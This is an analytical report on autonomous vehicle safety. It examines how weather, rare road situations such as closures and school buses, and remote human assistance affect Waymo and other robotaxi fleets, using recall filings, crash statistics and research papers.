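Slowing down solves much of the problem on city streets. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 11 metres per second (25 miles per hour) stops in about 12 metres, well short of the pedestrian. From 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour) it needs more than 60 metres, so the same fog is far more dangerous on a freeway.

Moderate rain weakens a lidar signal less than fog does, because raindrops are larger than fog droplets and much further apart. Water on the sensor covers and spray behind lorries, which can look like a solid object, cause more problems than the falling rain. A wet road also reduces tyre grip, reflects headlights into the cameras and sends laser pulses forward instead of back, which can make lane paint harder to detect with lidar.

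The effect of rain and fog on the crash rate is less certain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) fitted a statistical model to 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. The model's explanatory variables included the share of operating hours with rain or fog. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect of rain was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.41, and that of fog was −0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.43. Before it was given any crash data, the model assumed an effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the crashes added almost no information about either. This is unsurprising, because four cities provide only four different amounts of rain. A better estimate would need the miles driven in rain, but Jang had mileage only by city.

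### Low sun and darkness

When the sun is low, stray light enters a camera's lens and washes out the contrast across the image. In the dark, a camera can make up for the lack of light with a longer exposure, but a car at 25 miles per hour moves 11 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so nearby objects blur. It can also amplify the signal, but that amplifies the noise as well. Darkness doesn't hamper lidar, but direct sun adds background light that can shorten its range. Neither darkness nor sunlight affects radar.

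Cars with only cameras have had the expected trouble with light. NHTSA has examined crashes in glare, and since October 2026 Tesla's Austin taxis have stopped at 11 pm. The sun sets in Austin at about seven in October, so the taxis still drive for several hours in the dark, but Tesla's record will contain no evidence about the hours after 11 pm.

The best-known finding about light comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). The study compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash than human-driven vehicles in most situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high while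 turning.

These figures compare automated crashes with human crashes and use no mileage, so they can't show that automated cars crash five times as often at dusk, though news reports often repeat them as if they did. If 5 in every 100 automated crashes happen at dusk and 1 in every 100 human crashes do, the odds ratio is about 5.2, whatever the two crash rates are. The ratio would also rise if automated cars only got better at avoiding crashes at noon. Dawn and dusk are short, so the estimate also depends on a small number of crashes.

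The sample is also dated, because Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles since the end of 2024. The turning result looks out of date, at least for Waymo, whose cars now have far fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers do. The dusk result could still hold, since Waymo's counts by type of crash don't separate dusk from noon, and low sun is a physical reason to take it seriously.

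### Standing water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). Ten days later Waymo filed a recall covering 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*).

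According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the software had recognised a hazard but chose the wrong response when it only slowed the car, perhaps partly because depth is hard to measure from a moving car. Still water hides the road, reflects the sky and deflects most laser pulses away from the sensor, so a shallow puddle and a two-foot flood can look alike. A car with an accurate map could in principle estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water's edge with the mapped height of the road, but it would have to do so before reaching the water, which leaves little time on a fast road.

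Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits, update its maps and keep cars out of areas prone to flash floods. In the failure-rate formula, this lowers the share of miles driven near floods but does not change the failure rate in floods. A full software remedy was still in development in mid-May. That month another empty Waymo entered a flooded street in Atlanta, and Waymo paused service there. It also paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms (Quartz, 2026).

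On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city usually gets in the whole month, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet, but it did not stop the service until after 11 am. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger described half an hour of failed attempts to move the car from a flooded intersection. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes cars blocking intersections, seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water.

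The San Antonio car was not cautious enough about water, while the San Francisco cars seem mostly to have been too cautious. Changing how much water the software will accept reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, Waymo needs a better estimate of depth. Stopping the whole service avoids both errors, and Waymo did this before the next storm, suspending Bay Area rides from 4 am on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

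Pausing the service is a sensible use of an operational design domain, and the mayor welcomed it, but it leaves riders without the service and removes the worst weather from Waymo's mileage. People also drive into floodwater, and none of these reports compares how often they and Waymo's cars do so.

### Snow

Snow combines most of the earlier problems. Falling flakes scatter laser pulses and block cameras, and slush sticks to sensor covers. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs, and ploughed banks change the shape of the street, so live sensor readings match the stored map less well. Snow and ice also reduce grip the most. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour stops in about 12 metres if it can brake at 5 m/s². It needs about 30 metres at 2 m/s², a plausible figure for packed snow, and about 60 at 1 m/s² on ice.

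Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company handles each of these. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software classifies the surface as snow, slush, ice or normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also shares what it learns about the weather with the other cars in the city. Waymo practises skids on closed courses and uses simulation for rare events, such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company was still adjusting how it charges the cars in the cold and where it drops people off when a snowbank is in the way.

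By October 2025 Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, which is useful for training but shows little about safety. Even if Waymo drove 100,000 snowy miles without an injury crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its crash rate at 30 injury crashes per million miles, about eight times the average human rate on the streets where it drives. People crash more often in snow, so the fair benchmark is higher than that average, but so few miles still couldn't show that Waymo matches it.

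Evidence on driving in snow should come from Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September 2026. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts Denver's snowfall at about 56 inches a year, or 47 by the airport's 30-year average, against less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served. The company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow or wait for it to clear. It had hoped to test in Denver the winter before, but the season was warm and dry, and Waymo told Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, that it would use data from snowier cities instead. In late November 2026 it was still testing in snow and had no public record of driverless service in those conditions. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California,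 Berkeley, answered "We'll see" when asked whether the cars would be safer than people in Denver's bad weather and roadworks.

Regulators differ on who decides whether a driverless car is safe. The Next Web notes that under European Union rules, the authorities must approve a system's weather limits, and the car must reach a safe state when it meets them. In Colorado, Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that a city official told a Denver City Council committee that Waymo had ticked a box certifying that its technology was safe, and that no public official had weighed in.

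### Entering a new city

Waymo's preparation in Denver took about a year. In September 2025 the company began collecting three-dimensional data on the streets, with employees driving. The software then drove while an employee sat ready to take over. In the summer of 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it would remove that person in Denver and three other cities and carry only employees as passengers at first. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, found cars shuttling employees in August, often with nobody inside on the way to a pickup. A Waymo manager called these employee trips "our final test" in CBS News' *Waymo eyes public launch of robotaxis in Denver*. The public service then began with invited riders in an area of about 60 square miles that excluded the airport.

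Waymo goes through the same stages at different speeds in other cities. In Philadelphia, it moved from manual driving in summer 2025 to supervised automated driving in December, and had not yet gone driverless in March 2026.

Each stage can reveal local problems, but some appear only after launch. In Denver, a Waymo drove past barricades into a farmers' market. A city official told the council committee that the car had mistaken a road closure sign, which someone had moved, for the edge of the road. Another Waymo drove onto wet asphalt. Police had attended only four crashes, all minor, and did not consider Waymo at fault in any. This record covers 60 cars over two months, which is reassuring about gross failures but too little to measure rare ones.

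### Learning a city from its map

For systems that learn by copying people, the slow part of this process is collecting examples of local driving. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving software could adapt to a new city without these examples. They trained software to imitate people in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston, then ran it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore scenes. Software trained to imitate people in the same number of Singapore scenes reached its goal in only 55%, so the training data were limited even without a change of city.

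Their method, called NOMAD, needs only a lane-level map of the new city and rough facts such as speed limits and traffic density. It works in three steps:

1. Build a simulator from the map, with cars placed at plausible starting points and given destinations.
2. Let copies of the Boston-trained software drive all the cars at once. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
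3. Penalise the software for abandoning actions that the Boston version considered likely, so that it keeps driving like a person except where the new streets demand something else.

After a billion simulated steps, which took 72 hours of graphics-processor time, the software reached its goal in 87% to 94% of Singapore scenes, depending on how strongly the researchers favoured success over resemblance to human driving. Failures in which it left the road fell from 36.0% of scenes to 0.9%, those in which it collided fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and those in which it only ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%.

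The same practice on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore, so the local map mattered. Cars that practised in Singapore without the Boston starting point nearly always reached their destinations but drove less like people. Adding recordings of human driving in Singapore improved on NOMAD only modestly, which supports the researchers' view that road layout accounts for much of the difference between cities.

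This result covers only path planning in simulation. The simulator tells each car where the others are, so it can't test whether cameras and lidar work in tropical rain. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and in the main test copies of the same software drive every moving car. Real Singapore drivers would be less predictable, and Wang and colleagues accept that a map doesn't capture local driving culture. If a scene covers roughly 100 metres, a collision in 0.7% of scenes would mean one about every nine miles, which would be disastrous on a real street. The researchers, one of whom has funding from Waymo, present the method as a cheaper way to adapt software and don't claim it is ready for the road. A commercial system also starts from far more data, so we can't use the 58% failure rate before practice to predict how Waymo would do in an unfamiliar city.

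### How far an old record should count

A company entering a new city has a long record elsewhere and almost none there. Insurers have a standard way to combine the two, which they call credibility weighting:

$$\hat{\lambda} = Z\,\lambda_{\text{own}} + (1-Z)\,\lambda_{\text{all}}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w+K}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{own}}$ is the crash rate in the city, $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ is the average rate across all cities, and $w$ is the number of miles driven in the city. The weight $Z$ runs from 0, when the estimate uses only the average, towards 1, when it uses only the city's own rate. $K$ is the typical variation of the rate within one city divided by its variation between cities. When cities differ a lot, $K$ is small and the city's own rate gets most of the weight after relatively few miles, whereas similar cities and noisy local figures make $K$ large and give the average more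 weight.

Jang applied the formula to the 648 Waymo crashes. The rates include every crash that companies must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, so they are much higher than insurance claim rates.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight $Z$ | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
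| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |
| All four | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

These weights imply that $K$ is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would count for half of its estimate only after 56 million miles of driving there. Suppose a new city has 4 crashes in its first 2 million miles, a rate of 2.0 per million miles. Its weight is 2 ÷ 58, or about 0.03, so the blended estimate is 0.03 × 2.0 + 0.97 × 5.59, or about 5.5, only slightly below the 5.59 it would be without the local record.

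That seems too sceptical, and the reason is $K$. Jang estimated the variation within each city from differences between quarters and software versions, which were large. If crash counts within a city varied only by random scatter around a steady rate, the same table would give a $K$ of less than one million miles, the new city's weight would be about three-quarters, and its estimate would be about 2.9. How much a local record should count therefore depends mainly on how steady the crash rate is across software releases and seasons, which pooled mileage does not show.

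The mileage estimates behind the table are another source of error. Jang estimated each city's recent miles from its share of Waymo's total to date. Waymo had driven little in Austin before 2025, so this method probably gives Austin too few recent miles and so too high a rate, and gives Phoenix too many miles and too low a rate.

The average is also a poor guide to a city unlike the others. Jang's more elaborate model instead uses an average that gives more weight to similar cities, and it rates Denver as most like Austin (0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical) and Phoenix (0.74). The similarity scores are based on road layout, population, land use and past human crashes, but not weather. The model accounts separately for rain and fog, but not for snow. As a result, it gives Denver the narrowest range of three prospective cities, 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, although none of the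 four cities in the data has winters like Denver's.

Its central estimate for Denver, 0.98, is also about a third of the lowest rate in the table. The formula for new cities appears to leave out the effect of the software version, and the version that nearly all the cars ran multiplies the rate by about six. Including that effect would raise the Denver estimate to about 6, close to the average of the four cities.

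Jang tested the approach by hiding each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did far better than a single shared rate. But drawing more on similar cities did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage. Chuang counted 11 cities with Waymo service before Denver, so a fair test may soon be possible if the newer cities build up enough crashes and miles, including some miles in snow.

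## Why do rare situations keep causing failures?

Waymo can see a snowstorm coming and keep its cars parked, but it gets no such warning of a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago, a school bus that has just stopped, or a police officer standing in a junction. Each accounts for a tiny share of a fleet's miles, yet Waymo filed four recalls over them between December 2025 and November 2026, in addition to the one over floodwater.

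### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Beginning the following April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day, according to the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures and its response to them.

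On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that his car sped up among construction signs and that police chased it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars and sends them new software, so they did not have to be taken to a garage.

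The filing gives two causes, which may have acted together. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them because its planner rated another hazard, perhaps a merging vehicle, as more dangerous.

Waymo addressed both problems with new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had strayed into a closure. It updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Passengers returned to Phoenix freeways on 29 July, as *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reported, with other cities to follow.

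By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the recall documents. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes this as a manoeuvre in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. The Highway Patrol was holding traffic back so that crews could clear debris. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the Waymo with their cruisers before it stayed back with the other traffic.

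California's order followed on 11 November. It covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for carrying passengers and for testing, and has no end date. The Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrections Waymo made after May. The department will consider lifting the order once Waymo supplies evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in its other cities. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes a company statement that called the events "largely isolated incidents".

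On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was still to stay off freeways. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and it moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

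### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the arm folds back. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo clearly explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

1. The software had for some time included a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses.
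2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature then made the car drive on.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. Waymo updated 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. By then it knew of 12 police citations for the fault and no collisions.

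The violations continued in Austin, where every school bus carries cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, since most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

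At least one of the later cases had a different cause, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update could not have prevented that answer. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

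The school district's police had recorded 24 violations by Waymos and more than 7,000 in all. Waymos therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the violations, so they did worse than other drivers if they made up less than 0.3% of the cars that met a stopped bus. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that their rate was perhaps ten times the human one, which would hold if they made up about 0.03% of those cars. Nobody outside Waymo can check that share, but it is plausible for a small fleet in a large city. An assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of those who received one citation did not receive a second, but comparing Waymo with people on this measure is unfair to Waymo, because most people meet few stopped buses in a school term and would rarely get a second citation even if they learned nothing from the first.

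### The Cruise crash

The most serious injury in this history happened earlier and involved another company's car. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded as it usually would to one, by pulling over out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

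Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. It lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly, and never carried passengers in driverless cars again.

Pulling over is normally the right response to a minor crash, and is one of the manoeuvres that take a car to a minimal risk condition. The engineers had prepared the car for a collision and for a pedestrian in the road, but the software had no adequate way to recognise that a pedestrian might be under the car.

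### The long tail

Each of these events seems like a fluke, but they all belong to the long tail of driving situations. An example with invented numbers shows why the shape of that tail matters as much as its size.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. The car would meet an odd situation every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an ordinary driver. A fleet driving 17 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, would meet 1,700 a month. Suppose also that after a single encounter with each kind, engineers perfectly fix how the cars handle it. After Waymo's 271 million miles, the fleet would have met 93% of the kinds, and a car would meet an unfixed one only every 150,000 miles.

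Now suppose there are a million kinds, each of which a car meets once in 10 billion miles. The car still meets an odd situation every 10,000 miles. But after 271 million miles the fleet has met fewer than 3% of the kinds, so even perfect repairs have removed fewer than 3% of the odd situations, whereas in the first case experience nearly solves the problem.

Real roads presumably have some of each. The engineers' question is how much of the tail they have already seen, and there is a simple way to estimate it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. It says that

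$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of events so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

If we pick an event at random from the log, the chance that it is the only one of its kind is $N_1/N$. Such an event would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next event on the road has almost the same chance of being new.

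If a fleet has logged 10,000 odd situations and 400 kinds appear only once, about 4% of the next ones will be of a kind not yet logged. At 1,700 odd situations a month, that is 68 new kinds a month. The estimate also distinguishes the two invented cases above, in which a car meets odd situations equally often. After 271 million miles, it would be about 7% with 10,000 kinds and about 97% with a million kinds, where almost every entry would be the only one of its kind.

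The method has several weaknesses for this use. It assumes that events are independent, so if analysts log seven cars at one closure as seven events, that closure no longer counts as a kind seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. It also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, which fails when a fleet moves to a new city or onto freeways. The result depends on how finely analysts sort events. Waymo had seen "construction zone" thousands of times before April 2026 if that is a single kind, but nearly every zone is new if each arrangement of signs, cones and traffic is its own kind. A new kind may also be harmless, so the estimate does not measure how much danger remains.

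### Why learning systems struggle with rare events

A neural network may not learn a rare situation from a single example. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who worked together on the accelerated testing method that discards uneventful moments, call this problem the curse of rarity.

During training, a computer repeatedly takes a batch of examples and adjusts the network to reduce its average error on them. Suppose one scene in a million shows cones that confusingly divide a closed lane from an open one, and each batch holds 1,000 scenes. Then only about one batch in 1,000 contains such a scene. The other 999 adjustments use no examples of it, and some may make the network's response to it worse.

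Penalizing the error more heavily helps only a little. If a mistake in that scene counts 100 times as much as the typical error in an ordinary one, it still adds only 0.01% to the average error. A change that improved ordinary driving by 0.02% and ruined the response to the cones would therefore still improve the average.

Developers can correct for the rarity of scenes such as road closures by showing them to the network far more often than they occur. But they can only do that with scenes somebody has recorded or thought to simulate. If they have few recordings of closures, the network may learn to recognize only the cones and roads in those recordings. If they show it too many closures, it may start to detect closures where there are none and brake in fast traffic.

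Rarity also makes a repair hard to check. Suppose a fault shows up once every 5 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 15 million miles without seeing it again before engineers could be 95% confident that the fault had become any rarer. Waymo's whole fleet would need most of a month to drive that far, and much longer if only freeway miles counted.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes that he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own road rules. For example, a stop sign on the side of a bus does not mean the same thing as one on a post. This may be part of the explanation, though Koopman does not claim that it is the cause. Waymo's own account of the August release points to a more conventional software problem, an interaction between two parts of the system.

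### Why a fix can miss the case next door

In all of the freeway incidents, a car drove into a closed lane, but Waymo's explanations differ. In April, the cars missed signs on ramps. In May, they went between cones, either to avoid something else or because they didn't recognise the construction zone. Waymo told reporters that the November recall concerned unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each repair addressed one cause, but several causes can lead a car into a closed lane.

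The traffic break on Interstate 280 shows that a repair for one situation may not cover a similar one. One of the June changes listed in Waymo's filing with NHTSA is an improved response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Interstate 280 had no construction zone, only debris and some patrol cars weaving across the road. If the filing describes the change precisely, the improved response would not have switched on. Engineers could add traffic breaks to the list, but they would still have to anticipate other situations, such as a farmer closing a lane with a tractor.

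Several of these failures also happened because the car followed a sensible rule when another should have taken priority. The school-bus fault came from a rule against holding up buses, the May incursions at least partly from avoiding other hazards, and the dragging in San Francisco from clearing the lane after a crash. The engineers had good reasons for each rule and had presumably tested each one, but the failures came from how the rules combined. Forty such rules form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most of these never conflict on a real road, but nobody can list in advance all those that do.

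Adjusting the balance between two rules can reduce one error and increase the other. If a car gives more weight to construction zones, it gives less to the signals that would make it swerve, and sometimes those signals will come from a lorry drifting into its lane.

### One driver in thousands of cars

If one Waymo mishandles a road closure, the next one probably will too, which is why the incidents come in groups: five cars in one day in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area, and three near Burlingame.

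Suppose 100 cars pass a road closure every night. If they have human drivers, each with an independent 2% chance of misreading the cones, about two will drive in on a typical night, and ten or more will do so on fewer than one night in 10,000. If all 100 cars instead run the same software, and 2% of closure layouts confuse it, no car drives in on 98 nights out of 100 and all 100 do on the other two. The average is two cars a night in both cases, but a road crew that can jump clear of one stray car may not be able to avoid 100.

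Real cars fall somewhere between these extremes. Waymos arrive at different moments in different traffic, so some will handle a closure correctly and others won't. People also copy each other. In April 2024, one Waymo pulled over in a coned-off area at a San Francisco on-ramp and other vehicles followed it in. Six Waymos ended up there, and the San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) quotes the company as saying that human drivers followed too.

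Shared software also causes other kinds of group failure. A new release can bring the same fault to every city within weeks, as the August 2025 release did. A single outside event can halt many cars at once, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco and appears to have happened to Apollo Go in Wuhan.

### Do fleets learn as fast as they fail?

The usual reply is that shared software also spreads corrections. When one driver learns from a near miss, other drivers learn nothing, whereas a correction to a fleet reaches every car. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days for the school-bus fault and 3,871 in 13 days after the May incursions. Group failures are also easier to notice, since news of seven cars in a closure on one day will reach a safety committee by the next.

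The record supports the speed of distribution better than the speed of learning.

| Failure | First known event | Update across the fleet | Similar events during or after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past school buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | Further passes, the last reported on 25 March 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November 2026 |
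| Moving off against an officer's signal | 8 May 2026 | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | Attempt to pass a police traffic break, 6 November 2026 |

The school-bus case is the most encouraging of these. If Waymo's statement about citations is right, the cars went from repeated violations to none in about six months, and they were driving more miles by the end. That would be real learning, though slower than the December recall implied. The freeway case is worse, because Waymo was again keeping its cars off freeways seven months after the first incursions and four months after the remedy reached every car. The remedy may have prevented many incursions, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they passed.

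A fleet can also learn only from events that someone notices. Waymo found the first school-bus case itself, which speaks well of its monitoring. But Koopman observes that most of the later reports came from Austin because the buses there have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. Without cameras or witnesses, the company's own logs are the only source.

The other half of the reply is that hardly anyone got hurt, which is true of Waymo's part of the record. The company reported no injuries or collisions in the autumn freeway incidents, and the school-bus violations caused no known collision. Investigators are separately examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, but none of these reports ties it to the school-bus fault. Waymo adds that its sensors and collision avoidance kept working while its cars drove past the buses.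 This is a fair point, because a car can break a rule about buses and still brake for a child.

Yet 11 incursions without an injury are too few to show that the risk is low. The true chance of an injury could still be as high as about one in four per incursion, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. It is probably far lower, because the cars are good at avoiding collisions. Waymo's injury statistics can't confirm this, since they include no freeway miles. Incursions are also more dangerous on freeways than on city streets, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 56 miles per hour needs about five times as much road to brake as one at 25, and the workers behind the cones are on foot.

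## How much human help do driverless cars still need?

When a driverless car's software has trouble interpreting an unusual scene, it can request help from a remote worker, as the Waymo in Austin did before it passed a school bus in January 2026. Every American company with driverless vehicles employs people for this kind of work, and other people help the cars in other ways.

### Four kinds of help

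Tesla's Austin taxis at first had a safety monitor, a person who rides in the car and can intervene. Yet in letters from seven companies to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Tesla describes the service as "fully autonomous" from its first month.

Remote driving means that a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. It is very sensitive to delay, because the picture has to reach the person and the command has to travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report on those letters from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 25 miles per hour covers more than 3 metres in that time. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward place. The operator can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less and can't go faster than 10. Waymo has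 a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

Remote assistance, in which the software keeps doing the driving, is the help that companies rely on most from a distance.

The fourth kind of help is physical. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports that Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Tow trucks collect cars with worse problems. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* describes depots that each have about 70 workers, who park, charge, repair and clean the cars.

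### From the car's question to the person's answer

The companies' letters describe roughly the same sequence, with some differences in detail:

1. The software meets a scene it can't interpret with enough confidence, such as cones across a hotel's pickup lane. It may stop the car, and it sends a request with a view of the scene and sometimes a proposed plan.
2. The company's system passes the request to a free worker. At Waymo, this must be someone with a certificate for that type of request.
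3. The worker answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment, and follows it, delays or rejects it.
5. The worker returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a path suggested by a remote worker because a cyclist was about to enter it. The workers don't watch the cars between requests. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and 250 to those in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", mostly because the worker has to look and think. Meanwhile, the software keeps working on the problem, and according to Waymo it resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies.

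Outsiders usually can't tell when a driverless car is getting remote human help. In November 2025 Brooks saw an empty Waymo try three times to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out behind the truck. Brooks walked towards the car to make it reverse. Eventually it turned halfway round, paused for a few seconds and drove off uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it where to go, which is plausible, but the car might have chosen the route without help.

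### What the companies disclose

Markey asked the seven companies how often their cars use remote assistance and how often the advice changes what the car does. None gave a figure.

| Company | Where the assistants work | Assistants on duty | How often vehicles need help | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 70, for more than 3,000 cars | Not published | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
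| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not published | Not published | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Several American centres | Not published | Not published | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not published | Not published | No |
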